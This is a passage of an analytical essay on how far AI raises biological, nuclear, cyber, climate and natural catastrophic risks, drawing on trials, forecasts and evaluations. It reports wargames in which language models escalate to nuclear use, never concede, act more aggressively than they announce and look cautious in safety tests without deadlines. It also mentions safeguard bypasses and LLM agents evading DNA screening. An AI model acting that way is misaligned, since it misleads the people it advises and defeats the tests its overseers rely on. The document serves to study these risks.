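A company can therefore put a model in one of these categories because it cannot rule out the danger. That is a sensible way to decide when to add safeguards, but it does not measure risk. In a test Anthropic ran in 2025, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without, and Anthropic turned on stricter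 protections for the model. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial also had access to Opus 4, but their success in the laboratory did not clearly improve. The results are compatible because writing a better plan is different from carrying one out.

Companies also revise the definitions. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the 2026 wording, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that saved an expert team a lot of time might meet only the old wording.

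In November 2026 Anthropic again decided that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used the model on difficult scientific problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for teams using Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed it. The exercise is fairly good evidence that AI saves experts time, and the low feasibility scores give some reassurance about what they can produce with it.

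### From test results to the risk of an epidemic

None of these tests measures the probability of an epidemic, which also depends on how many people want to cause one and how often they would fail for other reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work.

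Most of the forecasters did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This does not mean that the annual risk is 1.5 per cent, because experts who thought this ability was years away may have assumed that a model with such a score would also be very useful in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues' trial, which included o3, suggests that the score is a weaker sign of danger than that.

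*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) about the trial. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 12 per cent of novices to succeed without LLMs and 27 per cent with them. The virologists overestimated the most, at 30 and 40 per cent. After learning the results, 65 of the 77 answered again, and their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

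Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5 per cent without. Their median estimate then rose to 0.7 per cent. The forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to only roughly double the risk of an outbreak, so uplift is not the same as m. That makes sense if many outbreaks would come from accidents, which this survey counted, or from people who do not need an LLM's help.

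*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reaches a higher multiplier by considering only lone attackers. Its model combines historical cases with expert estimates. If AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. The report equates this increase to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

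The table applies the formula for the AI-attributable share to these estimates.

| Source and assumption | Annual risk before | Annual risk after | Multiplier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI matches top virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 | 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 | 76% |
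| The same, with safeguards | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 | 25% |
| Parry and colleagues: fivefold uplift in a repeat trial | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 | 57% |
| GovAI: lone attackers with much better AI help | 0.15% | 1.0% | 6.7 | 85% |

The shares are approximate because the forecasters' starting figures already include the effect of whatever AI they expected by 2028. The multipliers are for hypothetical levels of AI ability, so they are not estimates of AI's effect today. The forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent. For biology, the evidence supports premise 1 in the sense that AI probably raises the risk and could come to raise it several times over, but it does not yet show that AI accounts for most of the risk.

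### Which safeguards reduce the risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, safeguards lowered the median expert's estimate from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, removing about 89 per cent of the risk that AI had added. The experts were judging AI and biological safeguards together, so the result doesn't show what work on AI would achieve alone, though advocates of concentration could cite it as proof that such work is effective. Developers would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and prevent users from tricking the models into giving dangerous answers. The law would also require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and what they order.

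The combined figure does not show how much DNA screening and limits on AI each contribute. If each alone would stop two thirds of the added danger, and they fail independently, together they would stop eight ninths, or 89 per cent. But the total would be the same if one stopped 89 per cent and the other nothing. An attacker who needs both a chatbot's advice and a DNA order fails if either is unavailable, so work on screening can remove much of AI's contribution to biological risk without any research on AI.

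Companies have already adopted some of the AI-side measures. Anthropic's generally available Fable model blocks most biology research requests, and organisations must apply for access to a less restricted version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported an 11-month gap in the company's filters. SecureBio has found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). In Zhang's study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Wain-Hobson recounts that one user Anthropic banned in 2026 was back within days.

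The larger weakness is that a company's filters apply only to its own models. The experts' scenario required all the most advanced models to be proprietary, but several developers publish theirs for anyone to download, and users can remove the safeguards from those copies. Fixing this would take legislation or an agreement among developers, a much bigger task than improving one chatbot's refusals.

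DNA screening works regardless of which model an attacker used, because a digital design does no harm until someone makes it. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) recommends it for this reason against both chatbots and design tools. However, a report from the Belfer Center at Harvard noted that US rules covered federally funded research but did not bind every private supplier. The government has since imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts gave these rules what *Science* called "tempered praise" (in an article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*).

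AI also threatens screening itself. The overview *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that LLM agents did better than the median expert on a computer test of evading it. Screening companies will therefore need people who understand both AI and biology, and their work would be at the intersection of the two fields rather than general AI work.

### More laboratory work and more accidents

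Most of the studies so far concern people who intend harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers should pay more attention to biosafety, the prevention of accidents and other unintended releases. Laboratory accidents have a long documented history in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. GovAI expects AI to increase the amount of advanced biological work and the number of people and groups attempting it, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories without proper safety procedures. Because they mean no harm, a chatbot that refuses to help terrorists may well help them.

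The argument rests on a forecast, since GovAI does not measure how much extra work AI has caused or how many accidents have followed. Automated laboratories could also reduce accidents if they made fewer mistakes than tired technicians. But if the number of risky experiments doubled and the accident rate per experiment stayed the same, the number of accidents would double, even if AI did not help anyone with bad intentions. GovAI notes that most laboratory accidents do limited damage, and it treats biosafety as a foundation for measures against deliberate attacks, not a replacement for them.

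Its four priorities combine AI policy with ordinary biosafety. Developers would require users to prove they meet biosafety standards before giving them access to models with high-risk biological abilities. A central registry would collect reports of accidents and near misses involving AI. Insurers, grantmakers and investors would check safety standards before committing money. Self-driving laboratories, in which machines choose and run experiments, would have rules on physical containment and on when to stop an experiment for review. Only the first priority depends on AI developers, and someone who knows how to run a laboratory safely would still have to set that standard.

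## How far AI raises nuclear risk

AI will probably not add many governments to the nine that already have nuclear weapons, whereas in biology much of the worry about AI concerns people who have no weapon yet. Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that using AI to design warheads takes a lot of data from past tests. The oldest nuclear powers have that data, so they would gain the most. China could be an exception if it obtained such data or resumed full-scale testing, because it can afford the computing. AI's effect on nuclear risk therefore depends mostly on how existing nuclear powers watch for attacks, protect their forces and decide whether to launch.

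The public evidence on how far AI raises nuclear risk consists largely of expert judgement and simulations. Researchers cannot test nuclear war in a trial, as they tested novices in a laboratory, and governments keep most details of their nuclear systems secret.

### Warning and command

Leaders get warning of an attack and give orders about nuclear weapons through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. The US network has more than 200 programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that 30 specialists who met in February 2025 broadly agreed that AI is already in parts of these systems, mainly early warning and signal processing. The American software is an older type that follows programmed rules, for example to combine data from several command centres. It is unclear whether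 the government is considering the kind of AI behind chatbots for NC3.

Long sorts possible uses by how much risk they would add to existing arrangements.

| Function | Possible use of AI | Long's view of the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Predicting when equipment will need maintenance | Modest or negligible |
| Planning | Sorting satellite images, working out bomber routes | On the lower side |
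| Situation monitoring | Combining radar and infrared data to detect missiles | Modest |
| Decision-making | Giving a president information, and later advice | Grows with each step towards advice |
| Force direction | Finding working links to carry orders | Lower |
| Force direction | Reassigning missiles to new targets during an attack | High |

He doubts that using AI for monitoring would add much to the danger of a false warning starting a war, because American early warning is already highly automated and can already give false alarms. Comparing AI with the present system is the right way to work out AI's share of the risk, but it assumes that officers would doubt an AI warning as readily as they doubt current warnings. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false.

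Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over human judgement, could make such doubt rarer. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that people will follow a machine's directions even when they can see good reasons not to. A more accurate system could therefore be more dangerous. Suppose the present system gave ten false alarms a decade and officers believed one in a hundred. If AI halved the number of alarms but officers believed one in 25, the expected number of believed false alarms would double, from 0.1 to 0.2 a decade. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI spread across the whole system may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know.

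Long uses the American president's "Black Book", a paper binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, to show how a reference tool could gradually start giving advice. The same pages could appear on a tablet, which could then link to databases, predict what information the president needed and finally recommend a course of action. Each change might seem reasonable by itself, so the Federation proposes that no tool should move from supporting decisions towards making them without new tests and fresh approval.

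Some governments may want more automation for political reasons. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that, once activated, would enable a launch under certain conditions without further action by the leadership. Long attributes Perimetr to unclear succession and to distrust between civilians and the military, which made it hard to leave the decision to a successor or a general. A present-day ruler with the same problem might find an AI system attractive, though this would be among the riskiest uses of AI that Long considers.

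Armed forces and defence ministries decide how far AI enters NC3. American officers quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* hope AI will speed up decisions and help orders arrive quickly and securely, while keeping people "in or at least on the loop". Someone "on the loop" supervises a system that can act by itself, which gives them less control than having to approve each action. Jon Wolfsthal, then the Federation's director of global risk, said in Hirsh's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in NC3. The 2025 workshop concluded that much of the American system was too outdated to run AI straight away, which leaves some time to write rules while the government modernises it.

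### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A country can deter a nuclear attack if it can strike back afterwards. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks make this possible because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. AI might make them easier to find. American analysts already use machine learning to sort satellite images, since there are far too many for people to examine unaided. The Federation warns that if AI exposed hidden weapons, a government might feel forced to use them before it lost them.

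A government would have to find almost all of the other side's weapons to feel safe in attacking first. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all five is about 3 per cent. If the chance of finding each submarine rises to 90 per cent, the chance of finding all five rises to 59 per cent. Early improvements in detection might therefore matter much less than later ones. Countries with few weapons would become vulnerable first.

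The Federation gives no estimate of how much easier AI makes it to find submarines, and navies are unlikely to publish one. But a government could react to a danger that does not exist. Participants in the 2025 workshop feared that states would make worst-case assumptions about an adversary's AI, for instance that its launches were automatic. States might also assume the worst about an adversary's ability to track submarines.

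AI that helps one country find another's nuclear forces could raise nuclear risk even if no country uses AI in its nuclear command system. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, identify six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could increase the risk of escalation. A ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would address only some of them. The searching country's armed forces decide which sensors and software to buy, and the threatened government decides how to respond. That government could build more submarines, or order its forces to launch as soon as they detect an attack, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

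### Less time to decide

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine can arrive sooner. A president who wanted to launch before the incoming warheads landed would have only minutes to decide. Supporters of AI in NC3 hope that faster analysis will leave more of that time for thought, but some participants in the 2025 workshop thought it might encourage leaders to decide faster too. At the Federation's roundtable a year later, one panellist said that slow diplomatic channels help to calm a crisis. But the US Defense Department's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 presents military adoption of AI as a race.

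Doctrine, the set of principles on when and how a country would use nuclear weapons, creates much of this time pressure. A government with a policy of absorbing an attack before responding would gain hours or days to decide, far more than faster software could save. Submarines that can survive an attack make this policy possible, which is another reason losing confidence in them would be dangerous. The Federation recommends comparing AI with simpler technology and changes in doctrine before adopting it, a choice that heads of government and military planners would make.

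AI used outside the nuclear forces could also speed up a crisis. Experts told Hirsh that decisions about nuclear targeting and escalation are becoming harder to separate from decisions about conventional weapons. If AI helped an army destroy radars and command posts within hours, its opponent might not know whether the attack was preparation for a nuclear strike.

### Hacking and deception

Outsiders could also use AI to break into nuclear systems or mislead the people who run them. Speakers at the 2025 workshop said that hackers can bypass the safeguards of supposedly secure AI models almost instantly, and that an enemy might corrupt a military model's training data. A leader could also receive a forged message and have no time to check it.

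*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025) examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious interference with the climate as possible routes to extinction. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the report concludes that AI is unlikely at present to wipe out humanity by itself, but could do considerable damage if someone programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, considers nuclear war an unlikely route to extinction and pandemics a bigger threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*.

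RAND's report discussed three ways in which AI could bring about the use of nuclear weapons and considered two of them serious: deceiving people with authority over the weapons, and gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, an essay critical of the report, argues that the only reason RAND did not call these existential risks is that it thinks a single nuclear winter (the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun) is unlikely to cause extinction.

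That judgement is about the effects of a nuclear war, whatever started it, so it is little evidence of how much AI raises the chance of one. Someone worried about global catastrophes can still cite the report to support premise 1. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than AI doom.

AI developers have more influence over this route than over the others, because they can try to stop their models from helping hackers or attacking anything on their own initiative. But armed forces still choose how well to isolate their systems and how to confirm that a message is genuine.

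### Language models in simulated crises

Simulations are a more direct way to learn how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models act as the leaders of two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action that could differ from it. The two sides chose simultaneously from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

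At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two a simulated accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

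The models behaved differently, and GPT-5.2 changed sharply when games had a deadline. Claude never chose all-out war but threatened strategic strikes in 64 per cent of its games, and at nuclear levels it often acted more aggressively than it had announced. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of games and lost every match against another model. With a deadline, it used tactical weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of its matches. A safety test with no deadline would therefore have made it look far more cautious than it was. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

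The rules probably encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Both sides lost forces in nuclear combat, but a model playing to win still had a reason to escalate. Real leaders would also have to consider the deaths of their own citizens. Payne had no human players for comparison, and 21 games are too few to support firm statistical conclusions. He warned in February 2026 that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, and they since have.

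Payne summarises two earlier studies with similar results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation. The two teams shared members, so their results are not fully independent, and the models they tested are now old. Together, the three studies suggest that a tendency to escalate has lasted through several generations of models, at least in games.

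These games show how models play, and governments make decisions differently. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The results are more relevant to advice, because a staff officer who asked a similar model for options might receive a list that left out concessions. To test that, researchers would have to watch experienced people use such advice under pressure. *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, calls for wargames of this kind. The institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes an April 2025 meeting where more than 60 officials and experts discussed warning, targeting and decision support in four imagined futures. Participants concluded that no existing framework could credibly certify AI for military systems in general, let alone for NC3. Because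 the futures were hypothetical, the exercise is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of what is likely to happen.

### Promises of human control

Four of the five major nuclear powers have stated that humans should control nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022. China followed in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Russia, which inherited Perimetr, has not. The other nuclear-armed states are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

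These commitments are political statements, and the Arms Control Association describes the agreement between Xi and Biden as non-binding. American law goes a little further. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 financial year calls for a human in the loop, but governments could change or ignore such laws. In March 2026 the Federation was still asking the US government to define tight limits for decision-support tools.

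A government could keep its promise of human control and still leave open most of the ways AI could raise nuclear risk. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision. The promise also does not stop anyone from using AI to search for submarines. Participants in the 2025 workshop found no agreement on what human control means in practice, and outsiders would find it hard to check the software inside another country's command system. Long calls agreements on human control the "lowest-hanging fruit" and expects work on verification and transparency to be harder. Some people hope AI might help with that work.

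### Causes with little or no AI in them

Several developments that did not depend on AI have also made nuclear war more likely, or at least harder to prevent. New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It also provided for inspections and data exchanges, and without them each side has less reliable information about the other's forces.

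China has been building up its nuclear arsenal for years. The US Defense Department estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 operational warheads, about three times its 2020 estimate. American military planners must now think about two large nuclear rivals at once. AI may have some influence on the build-up, since China has a reason to build more missiles if it fears that better surveillance will expose the ones it has. But the build-up began before the recent advances in AI, and China has other motives, such as concern about American missile defences and its standing as a great power.

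Regional crises could start a nuclear war between countries that use little AI in their nuclear forces. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and Russia has repeatedly made nuclear threats during its war against Ukraine. AI-guided drones and targeting software may affect how such wars proceed, but they did not create the disputes over Kashmir or Ukraine.

Nuclear risk also depends on doctrine. In November 2024 Russia widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. The United States has never ruled out using them first, and its president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Governments could change any of these policies without changing their technology. In a companion paper to Long's, Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributes some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including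 the Cuban Missile Crisis, more to misperception, poor communication and organisational failings than to the bomb itself.

### Has anyone estimated AI's share?

Forecasters have estimated how AI might change the chance of a human-caused epidemic, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of the risk of nuclear war is due to AI. The multiplier of 1.5 in the worked example was invented, and there is still no evidence on which to base a better one. The Federation's 2026 roundtable did not settle whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous overall. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) identifies three factors that affect the level of risk: the role left to humans, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. An estimate would need figures for all three.

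Suppose that false alarms account for a tenth of nuclear risk without AI. If AI's only effect were to double the danger from false alarms, total risk would rise by a tenth, and AI would account for about 9 per cent of the new total. To raise total risk by half through false alarms alone, AI would have to make them six times as dangerous. Fear that AI could find hidden weapons could have a wider effect. If it made every crisis a fifth more likely to turn nuclear, total risk would rise by a fifth. Using AI to search for submarines might therefore matter more than using it in early warning, although public discussion concentrates on early warning.

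### Who could change these effects

Premise 3, that work on AI can change its effects, is weaker for nuclear war than for biology. The companies that make chatbots have little power over rule-based software in a warning centre or a navy's submarine-tracking programme, and alignment research is unlikely to focus on either. Defence ministries, armed forces and heads of government in nine countries make the relevant decisions, and these governments rarely publish what they buy.

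General AI work could still help if armed forces adopt commercial language models, because research that makes those models more reliable and harder to manipulate will reduce some of the danger. Companies can also refuse certain uses, and the 2026 roundtable suggested that they rule out giving their systems launch authority. But refusing may put a company in conflict with a government that wants the product. In February 2026 the Pentagon set Anthropic a deadline in a dispute over AI safeguards, and the Federation considers the dispute instructive for everyone working on AI and nuclear weapons. A government could also turn to another supplier or build its own system.

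Much of the remaining work requires knowledge of nuclear operations. Participants in the 2026 roundtable said that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers often do not know how command arrangements work or how leaders decide in a crisis. They recommended testing officers and software together, since a model that performs well alone may still mislead a tired crew. The Federation's final report recommends similar checks for what it calls nuclear-adjacent systems, along with independent review and records that investigators can examine later. This work spans AI and nuclear risk, and it can affect a launch decision only if the people who run nuclear forces agree to take part.

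## Climate, natural hazards, cyber attack and great-power war

Advocates of concentration usually support premise 1 with examples from biology and nuclear weapons. If AI raised only those two risks, that would justify AI work in those two fields but would not show that AI affects every catastrophic risk. In 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tested something close to this broader claim by tracing AI's influence on each of the main existential risks that Ord lists in *The Precipice*.

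### A map of AI's indirect effects

Their hypothesis is that AI's existing effects can make known sources of existential risk more dangerous, even if nobody ever builds AGI. The paper appeared a few months before ChatGPT, so its examples are mostly social media feeds, facial recognition and military software.

One of the two channels they describe is power. AI can change how states deal with each other, with large companies and with their own citizens. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Governments of every kind also use AI to watch their citizens. If that made a repressive regime permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe.

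AI also affects these risks through the information people receive. Social media companies use AI to pick the posts that hold people's attention, which are often the ones that make them angry. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that this spreads false claims and polarises the public. Fake videos also harm public debate, because people may believe them and politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

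The paper combines these effects in a graph. AI is on the left, its social effects are in the middle and the existential risks are on the right. Arrows in seven colours show the different mechanisms. The table lists the main routes.

| Source of risk | Routes from AI, according to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Rivalry between states makes a first strike more likely |
| Pandemics and biotechnology | Malicious users design pathogens; misinformation weakens public cooperation; rival states develop biological weapons |
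| Climate change | Misinformation delays action; computing uses energy; AI helps companies find and extract oil and gas |
| Natural hazards | No significant effect of their own |
| Unaligned AGI | Developers in a race neglect safety |
| Permanent repressive regimes | Governments use AI for surveillance |

The graph also includes general factors that could worsen any of these risks. AI may weaken political decision-making, and an arms race may draw money and attention away from other dangers. Some writers similarly warned during the Covid-19 pandemic that governments were neglecting climate change and nuclear proliferation.

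Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the graph to compare AI's effects by how many risks each one reaches. By this measure, relations between states are especially important because they bear on five of the six sources of risk, while surveillance bears on only one. They rightly call such comparisons highly uncertain, since an arrow from the energy used in computing to climate change counts for as much as an arrow from great-power war to nuclear weapons. The graph identifies risks for which the multiplier m might be above 1, but doesn't show how far above. The paper also leaves out AI's benefits, so the net multiplier could be below 1 for some risks.

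### Cyber attack

AI's effect on cyber attack is the easiest to measure. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gives advanced models self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. It then calculates the length of task, in expert time, that each model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

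AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the length of cyber task that AI can complete is doubling faster than the institute had estimated. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. At the slower rate, the length would nearly triple in a year, and at the faster rate it would grow almost sixfold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether this is the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks are becoming too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

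AISI also runs longer attacks on simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, in three of ten attempts. These networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access that a real attacker would have to gain. But AISI limited how much text the models could process on the shorter tasks, so those results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

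Harm does not necessarily increase as much as attackers' skill. About 50 experts at a July 2025 roundtable, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals still relied on fraudulent messages, stolen passwords and known software flaws because these methods made money. The roundtable took place before the models that AISI tested in 2026, so the experts' assessment may understate what attackers do now, though criminals still have little reason to replace methods that work.

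The experts expected defenders to use AI to find and repair software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. Attackers might then concentrate on deceiving people with forged voices and messages. But defenders have been slow to adopt the tools because analysts already face more alerts than they can handle and regulated companies must meet compliance rules. AISI reports that defenders have since used recent models to make significant advances in finding flaws.

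Most cyber attacks would not be global catastrophes in themselves, and RAND's six hazards do not include them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count cyber attack as a risk factor only because it can worsen relations between states. If they are right, AI could greatly increase hacking but only modestly increase catastrophic risk. Suppose that, without AI, cyber attacks would trigger one in 20 great-power wars, and that AI tripled the number of such attacks. The risk of a great-power war would rise by 10 per cent, and AI would account for about 9 per cent of the new total through this route. The effect could be much larger if attackers used AI to shut down power or water in many countries at once, but AISI's tests do not show how likely that is.

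AI developers have more influence here than in most other fields. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skill increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and autonomy, without special training. Developers would therefore find it hard to leave the skill out of a capable model. They can still decide who gets access and protect the model from theft, though the Federation's experts thought many companies guarded their models poorly. This gives some support to premise 3 for general AI work. But AISI also says organisations should invest in basic security now, which is field work that helps whether or not attackers use AI.

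### Great-power rivalry

AI may matter more for rivalry between great powers, but the effect is much harder to measure. Governments that believe they are in a race have reasons to refuse cooperation, cut back on safety and buy autonomous weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that this belief alone can do damage. In 2021 a US national commission on AI described America's technological lead as under threat. If Chinese officials take such statements as a sign that the United States means to hold China back, the race may intensify whether or not the commission was right.

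Even a modest effect of AI on great-power war could be important because such a war contributes so much existential risk, about 1.7 percentage points by Ord's estimates. If AI made that contribution a tenth larger, it would add 0.17 points, about 17 times his estimate of the existential risk from natural pandemics. But there is no evidence that a tenth is the right figure. The United States and China would disagree over Taiwan and trade even without AI, and nobody can observe how their relations would have developed without it.

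Rivalry is nevertheless one of the better cases for a programme that reduces several risks at once. If governments agreed on limits that slowed an AI race, developers would have less reason to neglect safety, and tensions between nuclear powers might also ease. Such an agreement would appeal both to people who worry about direct AI risk and to those who see AI as a risk factor. The negotiators would need to understand AI, but also to have experience of how rival governments reach and verify agreements.

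### Climate change

AI affects the climate directly through the energy it uses. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a 2019 estimate that training a single language model emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than a hundred-millionth of the roughly 37 billion tonnes the world emits each year from fossil fuels. Companies now train much larger models and run them for many more users. A more useful figure is Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's estimate that the entire technology industry produced between 3 and 3.6 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. Even if AI doubled the industry's emissions while everything else stayed the same, the world's total would rise by less than 4 per cent.

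A small increase in emissions would have little effect on the most extreme outcomes unless the climate were close to a threshold. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports an estimated probability of less than 1 per cent for warming above 4°C. If AI made that a tenth more likely, the probability would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. The assessment describes warming of 2°C as likely, but catastrophic only on a local to regional scale. Someone concerned with the many local disasters that climate change worsens would therefore have more reason to care about AI's energy use than someone concerned only with global catastrophes.

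The information route is harder to dismiss and harder to test. Governments need public support to cut emissions, and social media companies' algorithms may spread claims that weaken that support. However, people and companies with an interest in delaying action were spreading false information about the climate long before social media existed. To find AI's contribution, researchers would have to separate the effect of the algorithms from that of the campaigns, and then estimate how different policy would have been without the algorithms.

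### Asteroids and volcanoes

AI cannot make an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption more likely. Willis and colleagues put the chance of a supereruption, the largest kind of eruption, at about one in 15,000 a year, or roughly 0.7 per cent a century. They expect an asteroid impact that could devastate the whole world about once every 10 million years, and one that could devastate a country about once every 100,000 years. These rates come mainly from the geological record and astronomers' observations.

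AI could still make the consequences of a natural disaster worse. A government might have to evacuate millions of people while false reports circulated online, or cope with hackers during a food shortage. Both are examples of the general weakening of politics described by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who foresee no other significant effect of AI on natural risks.

These hazards still matter even though AI has little effect on them. In *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks*, Baum (2022) concludes that the risk from natural catastrophes may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found, and he finds flaws in the common argument that humanity's long survival shows the danger is small. Past survival is certainly weaker evidence about catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Small groups of hunters could live through a volcanic winter without power grids or international trade in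 grain, but billions of people now depend on both. If Baum is right, researchers who moved from volcanoes to AI would leave behind a larger risk than previously estimated, and their work on AI would do almost nothing to reduce it.

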